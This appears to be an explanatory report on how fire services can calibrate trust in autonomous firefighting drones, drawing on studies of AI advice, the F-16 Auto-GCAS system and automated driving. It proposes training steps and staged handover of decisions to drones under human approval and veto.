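Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people whether used cars were overpriced. Each person judged 16 cars with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Some also saw a written explanation. Explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People rejected 40.0% of the wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference small enough to be chance.

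The researchers also tested a display that a drone maker might easily copy. The AI based its advice on photographs and the car's specifications, and some participants could see what it concluded from each source separately. These participants accepted more of the correct advice (74.7%, up from 69.8%) but rejected less of the wrong advice (35.8%, down from 41.9%). They took agreement between the sources as proof and ignored the warning when the sources disagreed. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was no more accurate when its sources agreed.

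Accepting more advice helped in this experiment, because someone who accepted all of it would have been right 75% of the time, while the best group was right only 66.9% of the time. For every 1,000 judgements, showing people the two sources led them to accept about 37 more pieces of correct advice, but also 15 more pieces of wrong advice. The display therefore does net harm when the loss from accepting wrong advice is more than about two and a half times the gain from accepting correct advice. The loss is well below that for checking a hotspot, but in the earlier example of leaving a building unsearched, it was 99 times the gain.

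Showing "Thermal and ordinary camera agree" on a screen could therefore be risky. With a real drone, reports may well be right more often when the cameras agree, but the service has to measure how much more often. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate sources only when they conflict, and saying what the conflict means for reliability.

Other experiments had broadly similar results. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people without AI experience who read text explanations switched to the AI's answer 76.7% of the time when it was right and 73.3% when it was wrong. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants who had already seen an AI's prediction became more confident but no more accurate after also seeing its explanation. But in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), explanations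 changed neither people's confidence nor how much they said they relied on the AI.

None of these people were firefighters, and the car buyers had to look at each listing for at least 20 seconds. A drone officer may have less time and more training, so the exact percentages probably won't apply.

### Explaining a drone's decisions

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021), in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, studied a setting closer to firefighting. They showed 90-second videos of simulated four-drone searches to 78 online workers and seven people with drone experience, and asked them to imagine being emergency responders. In some videos, a drone explained an action based on a mistake, such as tracking an object it had misidentified as a person.

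When two events happened at once, 64% of the online workers understood both from short explanations, but only 48% did from detailed ones. Each video had only about 16 of these viewers, so the difference comes down to two or three people. That is weak evidence, but the workers' comments are consistent with it, since their most common complaint was that things happened too fast. Over 80% checked the drone's video or mentioned wanting to when there was one event, but only about 20% checked both videos when there were two.

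Five of the seven experts accepted the drone's false report of a person, so their experience did not protect them. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that explanations made people too ready to believe the drone. But they did not show the experts the same false report without an explanation, so the experts might have believed it anyway.

Their advice is still sensible. They recommend limiting an explanation to four pieces of information, because people could correctly report only about that many, and putting the picture beside the claim so that people can check it. For a detection, the label "warm, person-sized shape" beside the thermal image is more useful than a paragraph about how the software recognises people.

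Evidence that people can check also works better in other settings. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a large controlled experiment in which explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Links to sources and visible contradictions in wrong explanations were associated with less over-reliance. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI help, explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. A general warning that the AI can make mistakes is less promising. In a 400-person test also described in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a disclaimer and two other measures sometimes reduced over-reliance but generally failed to make reliance more appropriate.

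### What a confidence figure means

A confidence score is useful only if it is calibrated, so that reports marked 80% are right about 80% of the time. *Believing without Seeing* (2025) tested scores meant to rate the quality of an AI's explanations of pictures. The scores' calibration accounted for about 60% of the variation in users' accuracy, although the comparison covered only a few kinds of score.

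Well-calibrated confidence scores may not be enough to improve decisions. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) cites earlier work in which showing a model's confidence helped people calibrate their trust but did not by itself improve the decisions people and the model made together. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, stated confidence only weakly predicted whether people switched to the AI's answer. *Learning to Trust* (2026) found that people can learn how far to rely on a particular system's scores by practising predicting from them whether the AI was right. A drone officer who gets few chances to find out whether the drone was right won't learn much about how far to rely on its scores.

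When a drone reports that someone is in a room, a fire service could replace the software's confidence percentage with the drone's test record in similar conditions, such as "six in ten reports like this were right". That figure depends on how many of the test rooms had someone in them, so a commander should assume a higher chance if a neighbour says the family is at home.

Detection software usually gives a score to each thing it detects, so a report of "nobody found" has no score to show. The commander instead needs to know which rooms the drone searched and what share of victims it tends to miss in smoke that thick.

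### One alert, written twice

Suppose a drone searching a smoke-filled house detects what may be a person upstairs. A poor alert would be:

> Victim detected, second floor. Confidence 82%. Rest of floor clear.

The commander can't tell which room to send a crew to, whether the detection is ten seconds or ten minutes old, or what the 82% is based on. The message also calls two rooms clear that the drone never entered. The drone officer checks the picture, the flight path and the test record, and sends this instead:

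> There may be a person lying in the back bedroom on the second floor. The drone took the thermal image at 14:32, one minute ago. Smoke blocks the ordinary camera. In our smoke tests, six in ten reports like this were right. The front bedroom and bathroom have not been searched. Do you want a crew sent to the back bedroom now?

This version suits a screen, with the thermal image beside it, but it is too long for one radio message if people can hold only about four pieces of information in mind. Over the radio, the drone officer could start with what the drone detected, where, how sure he is and what he needs her to decide. Once she repeats that back, he can add the time and the unsearched rooms. He should do so even if she has already agreed to send a crew, because the crew may be able to check those rooms on the way.

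## Building trust through exposure and training

Even a well-worded alert is hard to use for someone who has never worked with the drone that sent it. *Firefighters' Perceptions on Collaboration and Interaction with Autonomous Drones* quotes the commander of the Swiss building-fire exercise as saying that without practising with the drone ten times, "I would never take the drone into a mission". He wanted to practise with it, as his crews do with their other equipment, to learn what it could do and where its limits were.

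Ten exercises would familiarize a crew with the drone's messages and controls but reveal little about how often it fails. The crew's judgment of its reliability might depend largely on luck. Suppose a drone misses one casualty in ten, and each exercise has one casualty. After ten exercises, about 35% of crews would never have seen it miss anyone, while about 26% would have seen it miss at least two people. Some crews might decide that the drone was nearly perfect and others that it was useless, although they had all used the same drone.

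Explaining the technology without letting people use it seems to change opinions only a little. In the UK and Spanish focus groups, firefighters heard about robot swarms but did not work with one. Carrillo-Zapata and colleagues found that the firefighters' ratings of robots' potential usefulness and of their own willingness to accept a robot's help rose only slightly by the end of the session. Both ratings were already high, so they had little room to rise. Participants also wanted robots to be quick to learn and cheap to train for, which may be hard to reconcile with ten practices.

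### A system that takes control from fighter pilots

The best-documented comparable case is the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS), which takes over an F-16 fighter that is about to hit the ground, pulls it up and returns control to the pilot. Pilots can fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, busy with something else or unconscious from the force of a tight turn. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to crashes of this kind.

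Work on the system began in 1984, but the Air Force did not put it into service until 2014, partly because of money and partly because of opposition from pilots. ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of slides from a society of air safety investigators, describes "fierce resistance" from pilots despite the lives the system could save. Koltai, Ho and colleagues report in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust* that some decision-makers still believed good pilots don't crash and so wouldn't need the system.

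In *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, Niedober, Ho and colleagues (2014) trace the turning point to a 2003 order to halve military accidents. A later analysis found that warning systems had not reduced the rate at which aircraft flew into the ground. It concluded that the Air Force could meet its target for fighters only by installing Auto-GCAS.

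### How it decides when to act

The software uses the aircraft's navigation system to locate the aircraft on a digital terrain map, then compares its projected path with the ground ahead. If the path leads into the ground, the software waits until the last moment, rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. It returns control to the pilot as soon as the danger has passed.

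The Auto-GCAS engineers wanted the system first to do no harm, then to avoid impeding the pilot, and only then to prevent a collision. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and if the system kept interrupting them, they would probably switch it off and lose its protection.

To find out what pilots would regard as an interruption, the engineers had them fly towards terrain and pull up when they reached the limit of their comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which helped show whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. The engineers concluded from these flights that pilots would accept an automatic pull-up if it began no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which a hard pull-up would still clear the ground. At 250 metres a second, an aircraft travels 375 metres in that time, and that margin has to allow for every error in the map, the aircraft's position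 and the projected path.

The same 1.5-second limit is why the engineers automated the pull-up instead of building a better warning. An alert pilot needs at least two seconds to react to a warning and begin a proper pull-up, so a warning that left enough time would come too early for pilots to accept. The only way to stay within the limit was to remove the pilot's reaction time.

The engineers also chose a manoeuvre that pilots already knew from their training. It starts no earlier than pilots would start it themselves, so it feels like something a pilot would do. A fire drone could similarly imitate firefighters, who often search a smoke-filled room by following the wall. If the drone did the same, a drone officer might more easily notice that it had skipped a corner, though nobody seems to have tested this.

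### What pilots thought after using it

*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) reports on interviews with 15 test pilots who had flown with Auto-GCAS. The pilots' trust depended most on the system avoiding false alarms. They also valued its reliability in tests, its familiar manoeuvre and a pair of arrowheads on the display that move towards each other as a pull-up approaches and meet when it begins.

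Koltai and colleagues asked the test pilots to mark on a graph how much they trusted the system when they first encountered it and how much they trusted it now. The 11 who completed the graph tended to start with too little trust and end slightly below calibrated trust. The researchers attribute the remaining gap to the "healthy skepticism" that test pilots learn in training. Most of the pilots interviewed were comfortable with a computer that does the whole job and then reports what it did.

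This is encouraging, but the graph compares trust with how capable each pilot *believed* the system was. A pilot who overestimated the system and trusted it accordingly would still be on the line. The pilots also had to remember their earlier trust, and they had helped develop the system, which may have made them more positive about it.

Experience made some of them bolder as well. Three of the 15 said Auto-GCAS would change how they flew, and one reported feeling more comfortable flying lower with it. The arrowheads could encourage this by showing pilots how much room they had left, so the test pilots disagreed about whether to display them by default. Other pilots thought the system would help their colleagues but that they were too good to need it. A fire service could see both reactions to the same drone, with one crew taking more risks because it is overhead and another not using it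 because they think they don't need it.

Ordinary pilots, who had not helped build the system, were a better test of trust in it. *AFOSR Study Evaluates Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Lachance, 2015) describes plans for a four-year field study at Air Force and Air National Guard bases. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reports first-year interviews with F-16 pilots about how their opinions had formed and changed, what they understood about the system and what they had heard about it. The pilots' trust was still evolving, influenced by both healthy scepticism and the system's record of saving lives.

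In an online survey of 142 operational Air Force fighter pilots, only 17 (about 12%) had experienced an activation of the system. Most of the others had to form their opinion of the system's most important action from training, its reputation and what colleagues told them.

### Stories about saved pilots

The Air Force could point to pilots whom Auto-GCAS had saved. The first credited save was in Syria and became public in February 2015. The following year, Aviation Week published a cockpit video of the system saving a pilot who had passed out (Jackman, 2016, *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot*). Air Force Reserve Command describes a saved pilot's visit to the base whose test squadron had proved the system. The meeting was held in an auditorium named after a squadron member who died when his aircraft, which lacked the system, flew into the ground.

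The number of pilots saved by Auto GCAS has grown slowly. In August 2020, Defense One's sponsored article *Lifesaving Auto GCAS Software being integrated into first F-35s* counted ten pilots saved in nine F-16s. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014, but this count is undated, so the total may be higher now. In 2026, Aviation Week reported that the Navy would begin fitting the system to its jets.

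A memorable video of a save doesn't show pilots how often the system works, but the Air Force also had test results. Air Combat Command reports 1,670 automatic pull-ups over 103 test flights without a failure. If those runs were independent and representative of real flying, the earlier formula would rule out failure rates above about 0.2%. The system could have prevented 98% of past crashes of this kind, which is a separate measure. A fire service should likewise separate how well its drone carries out a task from how often it detects that the task is necessary.

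Rumours can also damage trust. Koltai and colleagues came across gossip that Auto-GCAS had failed to prevent a crash, but the crashed aircraft did not have it. Some pilots who believed they had flown with Auto-GCAS had used a different system. Fire crews could easily confuse two drones from one supplier, or two versions of the same software. A short account of each incident, naming the drone and software version, would give people accurate information to share instead of rumours.

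The test pilots also said they were more likely to trust a new technology if another pilot presented it than if a manager or engineer did. That suggests asking a respected firefighter to introduce the drone, provided she has used it enough to describe its failures as well as its successes.

### Where the comparison with fire drones fails

Auto-GCAS has one task, keeping an aircraft from hitting the ground. A fire drone may map a fire, look for casualties and choose where to drop water, and a crew has to judge it separately on each task. The ground also matches the map from one day to the next, while a burning building may change between the drone's first and second passes.

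Pilots get clear feedback they can learn from, because the aircraft either clears the ground or it doesn't. But a fire crew that moves on after a drone reports "nobody found" may not discover a mistake until much later, if at all, so using a drone at more fires won't necessarily improve the crew's trust in it.

Auto-GCAS is also a backup that acts rarely and at the last second. If it fails to act, the pilot is usually no worse off than without it, unless he has been taking extra risks. A crew that leaves a room unsearched because of a drone's report relies on the drone from the start, and a casualty may die if the report is wrong. The engineers ranked avoiding interference above avoiding the collision, which suited a backup, but a drone that missed casualties because it was designed to avoid false alarms could be dangerous.

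The Air Force's way of earning trust does transfer. Its engineers measured what pilots would tolerate before finalizing the design, and tested the system heavily. Pilots could find out how often it worked, how it decided and what it was for, which are the three bases of trust that Lee and See identify.

Fire drones may resemble aircraft that can fly with or without a pilot on board. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (2025) reviews more than 200 hours of flight tests of one such aircraft between 2021 and 2023. It examines how trust rises and falls as the factors behind it change. A fire crew may have good reason to trust its drone less in August smoke than it did in spring.

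### What experiments on drivers add

Interviews can't establish whether experience increased the pilots' trust, because the researchers did not control what each pilot experienced. Experiments on automated driving provide stronger evidence of cause. Hergeth, Lorenz and Krems (2017), in *Prior Familiarization With Takeover Requests Affects Drivers' Takeover Performance and Automation Trust*, compared four groups in a driving simulator. Before the main drive, one group read about the signal to take over control, one practised responding to it, one did both and one did neither.

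Preparation helped drivers more the first time they had to take over than the second. This is useful for a fire service because a drone officer's first real take-over may happen with a crew inside the building. Trust rose in all four groups after they used the system, but the group with no preparation had the highest trust both before and after. Good training can therefore lower trust while improving performance. A chief who judged the training by whether crews trusted the drone more afterwards might cancel the most useful part.

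*The More You Know* (Kraus, Scholz et al., 2020) measured trust repeatedly during simulated drives. Trust rose as people used the system, dropped after a malfunction, and recovered as the drive continued without further errors. In the second experiment, drivers who had received clear information about the system beforehand did not show the temporary drop. The recovered trust may be unwarranted, because the cause of a malfunction can remain even when no further errors appear for a while.

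Other studies used cruise control that adjusts the car's speed to the traffic. In *Designer Driving*, Kazi gave each driver a version that was reliable all the time, half the time or never. Trust rose over time among those with the fully reliable version, but drivers' trust did not match their version's reliability. Using a machine may not be enough to teach people how much to trust it, even when it fails often.

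*Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC* (Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues) followed 15 drivers through ten drives on real roads with adaptive cruise control. Their trust changed most at the start and had largely settled by the fifth drive. They also tended to forget limitations they had read about but never encountered. Firefighters who are only told in a classroom that thermal cameras can't see through glass may likewise forget it before they need to know it.

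People can benefit from an automated system before they trust it. *Long-Term Evaluation of Drivers' Behavioral Adaptation to an Adaptive Collision Avoidance System* reports that collisions fell as soon as people drove with the system, while their trust and understanding improved later, with more use and training. Because the drivers had both more use and training, the study doesn't show how much the training contributed.

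Some people may remain uneasy whatever training they receive. *Long-term One-year Stability of Discomfort Perception in Automated Driving* tested 28 people in a simulator twice, a year apart. Those who were most uncomfortable the first time tended to be so again, and their initial trust was the most important personal factor. The participants had only a few drives, so longer training might do more. Still, a service shouldn't assume that a firefighter who is wary after an exercise wasn't paying attention.

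### Does seeing mistakes put people off?

Showing people a machine's mistakes can also backfire. In *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), participants watched an algorithm make forecasts, a person make them, both, or neither, then chose whose future forecasts would determine their pay. Those who had seen the algorithm perform, and therefore make mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human forecaster.

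A supplier that hides the drone's mistakes during training would only postpone the problem, because the crew would then see the first one at a real fire. People in those experiments were wrong to abandon the algorithm because it performed better than the alternative, but abandoning a drone that misses 40% of casualties in smoke may be sensible if the crew can search safely without it.

The driving experiments suggest that people can keep using a machine after seeing it fail. Kraus and colleagues' drivers had time to see the system work again, whereas Dietvorst and colleagues' participants had to choose whether to rely on the algorithm. This difference may explain why the drivers' trust recovered while the other participants abandoned the algorithm, but the tasks differed in many other ways. For a fire service, it seems wise to explain a failure before the crew sees it and to continue the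 exercise afterwards. If the exercise stopped for the day just after the drone had missed someone, the crew would mainly remember the miss.

### Training the drone officer

The drone officer needs more training than the rest of the crew because everyone else depends on his judgement. A drone officer in the Swiss trials described the equipment and interface as unfamiliar rather than bad, and thought it crucial that anyone watching a thermal image be able to interpret it. Participants suggested giving the job to an officer who understood both drones and fire operations.

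A service could teach firefighters about drones or teach drone pilots about fires. A pilot may fly better but not realise that a closed door matters to the search, while a firefighter may know that at once but mistake a reflection for a person. In Boonyard and colleagues' study, Thai firefighters preferred updates from a dedicated pilot, which is a reason for pilots and firefighters to train together where a service can afford both.

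Interpreting thermal images probably takes the most practice, and much of it can happen at a desk. An instructor could show the drone officer 40 short recordings from earlier tests, ask whether each contains a person, and then reveal the answer. The officer would get feedback 40 times in an hour or two, perhaps more than in a year of real fires. If the recordings include what the drone reported at the time, the officer could also practise predicting when its software is wrong. In *Learning to Trust*, this kind of practice helped people learn how far to rely on an AI's confidence scores.

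If half the training recordings contain a person, a firefighter may start to expect people more often than he should. The instructor should tell him how the mix differs from real searches and include plenty of recordings of empty rooms.

The drone officer has to practise reporting to a busy commander. In an exercise, the instructor could give the commander two other radios to answer while the drone officer reports an uncertain detection and two unsearched rooms. If the commander then believes the floor is empty, both need more practice. A service should train several drone officers so that it still has one when another is ill or on holiday.

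### A training sequence

A fire service could train its crews in five steps. The evidence for these steps comes from drivers and fighter pilots, because no study seems to have tested the whole sequence on fire crews with autonomous drones.

| Step | What the crew does | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| **Demonstrate limits** | Watches the drone miss a dummy behind a closed window, then find it with the window open | Experiments: clear information beforehand prevented a drop in drivers' trust after a malfunction |
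| **Practise normal use** | Carries out ordinary searches with the drone and drone officer | Driving studies and pilot interviews: trust usually grows with use, though not always to the right level |
| **Inject failures** | Deals with a frozen picture, a lost link or a missed dummy | Partly inference: drivers forgot limits they had not experienced, but nobody tested this exercise |
| **Practise take-over** | Takes control when the drone asks, and also when it should have asked but didn't | An experiment for the first case, inference for the second |
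| **Debrief** | Compares the drone's video and messages with where the dummies really were | Inference |

The window demonstration takes about five minutes and teaches the crew that the drone can fail and why it did. The next demonstration could use a sun-heated metal roof that sets off a false alarm. Showing failures like these is best done before the crew has seen an impressive rescue, so that the crew knows from the start which successes to expect.

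During normal practice, the service should vary the building, the smoke and the hiding places, because ten searches of the same training house may only make a crew good at searching that house. The drivers' trust had largely settled by their fifth drive, but their task was easier, so neither five nor ten sessions is a good target for a fire crew. A better target would be the ability to do specific things, such as correctly list the unsearched rooms in several different buildings.

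Instructors can deliberately cause drone failures during training so that every crew sees the drone miss someone, which would otherwise depend partly on luck. They can also freeze the video without warning and record how long the drone officer takes to notice. But if the drone is made to fail in half of the exercises, the crew may believe that it fails half the time. After each exercise, the instructor should tell the crew which failures were deliberate and give them the drone's real test record.

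The drone officer should practise taking over in some cases where no alarm sounds. The large-drone pilots whom Grindley and colleagues interviewed often stepped in before the system had reported a problem, and someone who has practised only with alarms may learn to wait for one. The officer should also practise handing control back, because he may be so relieved to have recovered the drone that he forgets to say who is flying it. Practising the handback matters more with a drone than with Auto-GCAS, which returns control to the pilot within seconds.

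The debrief should separate the drone's mistakes from the crew's. If the drone detected the dummy but the drone officer dismissed the detection, better detection software wouldn't have helped. The instructor can also check whether the crew's trust matches the drone's performance by asking each person how many of ten casualties it would find in thick smoke. If most of the crew say nine but the drone found six in tests, they trust it too much, even if the exercise went well.

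## Handing over decisions in stages

A fire service can hand over decisions to a drone one at a time, giving it more authority only when there is evidence that it can handle the next decision. For example, a crew that correctly expects its drone to find six casualties in ten would be foolish to let the drone declare a smoky building empty, but could sensibly let it choose which side of a hillside to search first.

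A drone that reaches a fire before the crew is a difficult case, because waiting for people gives the fire time to spread, and nobody is at the scene to correct a mistake. Suppose a caller reports smoke on a ridge three miles from the fire station. At 35 miles an hour, the drone gets there in about five minutes, while the fire engine takes 40. The drone officer is watching from the station, and the commander is on the road.

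### Five stages at one fire

At first, the drone only flies to the smoke, finds burning grass and sends a picture with the location. People decide everything else. A wrong report wastes a flight or a walk, as long as nobody turns the fire engine back because of it.

Next, the drone proposes options, such as wetting the uphill edge now or saving its water until the wind drops. The commander should record her own choice before she hears the drone's. Otherwise, her agreement may only show that she followed it. The most useful cases to review are the disagreements. If the two differ at ten fires out of 50, an experienced officer from another station can review those ten without knowing which choice was the drone's.

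If the drone's proposals prove sound, it can start to act on them after approval. It sends a request to drop water at a marked point, and the drone officer approves or rejects it. Before moving beyond this stage, the service needs to know that the drone rarely proposes a wrong action and that the officer rejects it when it does. If an officer approves 100 requests in two seconds each, the drone may be excellent, or the officer may have stopped checking. Instructors can test the officer by planting wrong proposals in exercises, such as a drop beside a tent with someone in it.

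In the next stage, the drone can announce a drop and go ahead after, say, ten seconds unless someone vetoes it. As with the take-over countdown, the drone officer's silence counts as consent. A veto therefore suits decisions where doing nothing is usually worse than a mistake, such as a second drop on a fire where the officer has already approved the first.

A veto can stop the drone but can't give it new information. *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions* (2020), which draws on brainstorming with firefighters, describes a scenario where people can do this. Drones are mapping a building when firefighters notice smoke coming from a different part of it. The firefighters add this to the shared information, and the drones change their own plan. The researchers modelled this scenario and did not test it, but the approach would be useful on the ridge. If the caller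 mentions a tent beyond the trees, the drone officer could mark the tent and let the drone work out a new route.

In the final stage, the drone acts alone within set limits, though a named person is still responsible for the flight. The drone might be allowed to make up to three drops before it needs approval again, provided the fire is smaller than a tennis court, the wind is below 15 miles an hour, and no person or vehicle is within 100 metres.

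| Stage | Decisions that suit it | Evidence needed to move up | Events that force a step back |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reports** | Where the heat is, how large the fire is | Known rates of misses and false alarms in these conditions | The drone misses a fire it should have found, or marks it in the wrong place: stop using its reports until someone finds the cause |
| **Proposes options** | Which edge to attack first, where to refill | Reviewers find its choices about as good as the commander's, and none dangerous | It proposes a drop near people |
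| **Acts after approval** | First drop on a fire, entering a new area | It does what the officer approved, and officers catch planted mistakes | It drops in the wrong place, or an officer approves a planted mistake |
| **Acts unless vetoed** | Repeat drops, the order in which drones attack | Vetoes are rare, and they reach the drone in time | A veto arrives too late, or the drone officer has to watch something else |
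| **Acts alone within limits** | Small fires far from people, before crews arrive | There is no higher stage, but the service repeats the tests each season and after software updates | The drone crosses a limit, loses its position, or detects a person or aircraft nearby |

Some of these events should take effect during the flight. If a person appears beside the fire, the drone has to immediately go back to asking for approval, even though it has done nothing wrong. Other events concern the drone's record, and the service can deal with them after the flight.

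A drone that meets the agreed error rate will still make some errors, so the service should not step back to an earlier stage after each one. Suppose the service has accepted that 2% of drops will miss and land harmlessly on empty grass. At that rate, it should expect about two misses in 100 drops, and would see five or more only about one time in 20. Five misses in 100 would therefore be a reasonable trigger for a step back. An error that could have hurt someone should trigger a step back the first time it happens.

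Any officer at the fire should be able to move the drone back a stage, just as any officer should be able to call a stop. Moving it up a stage should require a review by people who have seen the records.

### Authority for one task in one condition

The table shows how a fire service might choose a stage for each task and condition when its drone has a good record in clear air but a poor one in smoke.

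| Task | Clear day, nobody near | Thick smoke | Crew or crewed aircraft near |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Search open ground for heat** | Acts alone | Acts after approval: the drone officer approves each area and checks the images | Acts unless vetoed, below an agreed height |
| **Drop water on a small fire** | Acts unless vetoed | Acts after approval | Acts after approval |
| **Judge that a fire is out** | Reports, and a person decides | Reports, and a person decides | Reports, and a person decides |

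The last row probably won't change soon. Domenico Iannidinardo, whose company supplies wildfire crews in western Canada, told ASCE, the US civil engineers' society, that declaring a fire out would require ground crews "for the foreseeable future".

The chief executive of FireSwarm, the Canadian drone company, told Forrest that before its drones fight active fires, they would carry water from a lake to a portable tank, move equipment and help clean up after a fire. Starting with these easier tasks is sensible, because a bucket that misses the tank does little harm. But even several hundred successful deliveries would provide almost no evidence about whether the drone can choose where to attack a fire.

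The drone also has to determine which column of the table applies. If its software estimates whether the smoke is thick, the smoke may affect that estimate too. It is safer to use information that people or separate instruments can check, such as measured visibility, a radio call or a helicopter's position signal. If that information is missing, the drone should default to the harder condition.

A single threshold can also make authority switch back and forth too often. If the drone may act alone in wind below 15 miles an hour, and the wind varies between 14 and 16, the drone could gain and lose that authority every few seconds. The service could withdraw authority at 15 and return it only after the wind has stayed below 12 for ten minutes.

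The crew's arrival is the most important change in conditions, and it is fairly easy to detect because the commander announces it by radio. From then on, the drone needs approval for each drop. If it is already descending towards the fire, it should climb without dropping its water.

Crewed aircraft are a harder case because they may arrive with less warning. DroneXL reports that the US Forest Service logged a record 218 drone incursions over active wildfires in 2025, and that every unauthorised drone forces crewed firefighting aircraft to land. A pilot who doesn't know that a fire drone has launched itself may mistake it for an unauthorised one. If a fire service lets drones launch on their own, each launch should automatically alert the air boss.

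The drone's test record, rather than the crew's trust, should set the most authority the drone may have, and the commander can always allow it less. *Trust-Preserved Human-Robot Shared Autonomy enabled by Bayesian Relational Event Modeling* (2023) argues against simply matching a robot's autonomy to a person's current trust, because a person with low trust may ignore a capable robot or micromanage it. It proposes a robot that actively builds and repairs trust. For a fire service, high trust is at least as much of a problem, because an impressed crew would give the drone more authority too early.

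### When waiting costs more than a mistake

Approval costs time but prevents some errors. The drone should act alone when the time is worth more than the errors. If each minute of delay costs *c*, approval takes *t* minutes, acting alone adds *a* to the chance of an error, and an error costs *L*, then acting alone pays when *ct* is greater than *aL*, which is the same as

*a* < *ct* / *L*.

Suppose each minute of delay does 1 unit of harm and a wrong action does 100. If the drone must wait two minutes for approval, acting alone is better only when it raises the chance of an error by less than 2 percentage points. If someone can approve in ten seconds, the limit falls to about 0.17 points. If a crew is also working beneath the drone, a wrong action might do 1,000 units of harm, which would lower the limit to about 0.017 points.

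| Illustration | Wait for approval | Cost of a wrong action | Added error must be below | Clean runs needed to show it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before the crew arrives, nobody free to approve** | 2 minutes | 100 | 2% | 149 |
| **Before the crew arrives, drone officer watching** | 10 seconds | 100 | 0.17% | About 1,800 |
| **Crew working below** | 10 seconds | 1,000 | 0.017% | About 18,000 |

The last column uses the earlier formula to give the number of clean runs needed for 95% confidence. A service could plausibly manage 149 runs with planned burns, but hardly any could manage 18,000. So a service will probably never have enough evidence to justify giving up a ten-second approval for a drop near a crew.

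The calculation favours letting a drone act on its own before crews arrive and requiring approval afterwards. Before crews arrive, the person who could approve its decisions may be busy with other calls, and fewer people are close enough to be hurt. Once crews are there, someone can respond quickly to a request for approval, and a mistake can injure firefighters.

Walkers may be sheltering near the fire even when no firefighters are there, and until the crew arrives, nobody on the ground can point them out. A service that sets the penalty for a wrong drop at 100 because the ridge is "empty" relies on the drone to detect people.

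The error added by letting the drone act alone depends on both the drone and the officer who approves its decisions. If the drone would be wrong 3% of the time and the officer stops two-thirds of those errors, 1% remain with approval, so removing approval adds 2 percentage points. If the officer stops none of them, removing approval adds no error, and the formula will support autonomy however bad the drone is. The service should then find out why the officer catches nothing before removing him. The number of clean runs in the table is cautious because it limits the drone's total error rate, including errors an officer would have missed.

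The harm from waiting for approval also depends on when the drone arrives. Suppose a load of foam can put out a fire only in its first ten minutes. A two-minute wait does little harm if the drone arrives after four minutes, but may make the drop too late if it arrives after nine. The service could require approval close to the station and let the drone act alone at long distances, where it arrives with little time to spare. If it arrives after 20 minutes, the fire is already too big for one load to put out, so there is no reason to hurry the drop.

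### How three programmes divide authority

The five drones that Seneca has supplied to Aspen come closest to the pattern the calculation favours. HeliOps' *Firefighting Drones Move to the Next Generation* describes how a person sends the drones a position, marks areas they must avoid and can abort the mission. The drones fly to the position, find the heat, descend to between 15 and 25 feet and attack the fire in turn. When firefighters arrive, they decide whether the drones should make more runs.

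Accounts differ on what stage these drones have reached, including who starts the mission. HeliOps describes an operator launching the drones from an app, while DroneXL describes drones that launch themselves when a call comes through dispatch, under one remote supervisor. San Bernardino County's *County Fire Explores Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Technology for Early Wildfire Prevention* (2025) calls the aircraft "semi-autonomous", a more cautious word than the company uses. Aspen's fire chief, Jake Andersen, used the same word in a statement to CBS News. At a training session in August 2026, Zander watched a volunteer firefighter control one of the drones from an iPad.

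The second programme puts software from the company Rain into a Sikorsky Black Hawk helicopter. According to Lockheed Martin's *Rain and Sikorsky Test Advanced Aerial Firefighting Technologies Using Autonomous Black Hawk* (2025), a person on the ground uses a tablet to assign tasks, such as filling the bucket or finding a fire. The aircraft works out its path, allows for the wind and picks the moment to release the water. The person therefore approves tasks rather than individual drops. Safety pilots sat on board with their hands off the controls, so the tests don't show what would have happened with nobody there to take over. Lockheed Martin, which owns Sikorsky, says that commanders and pilots can choose how much autonomy they want for a mission. This would let them introduce autonomy in stages, but they would still have to judge which stage is justified.

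In the UK, Lancashire Fire and Rescue Service worked with the aircraft maker Windracers and two universities on a swarm that finds fires and coordinates its own response under supervision. One large aircraft and three smaller drones took part in a week-long trial at an airfield in Cornwall. In *Drone Swarms to the Rescue* (Magil, 2024), a Windracers manager said that the large aircraft flew pre-programmed routes at the time, while an operator monitored it without touching the controls. The swarm may have been making decisions about fires while the large aircraft's routine flights were still only automated.

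Company claims, fire-service statements and measured results support different conclusions about these programmes. The table also draws on Seneca's *Partnering with the Best*, Aspen Public Radio's *AI-powered drones are swooping in to help fight wildfires around Aspen* (2026), San Bernardino County Fire's *County Fire Explores Autonomous Air Attack on Wildfires*, Lockheed Martin's *Sikorsky and Rain Successfully Demonstrate Autonomous Flight with Wildfire Mission Autonomy* (2024) and The London Weekly's *Drone swarms could revolutionize wildfire prevention say researchers*.

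| Programme | Company claims | Fire-service statements | Measured results |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Seneca in Aspen** | Can attack a fire 5–10 minutes after detection (Seneca) | Could be a "game changer" for small fires without road access (Aspen Public Radio) | No success rate; used only on planned burns so far (Zander) |
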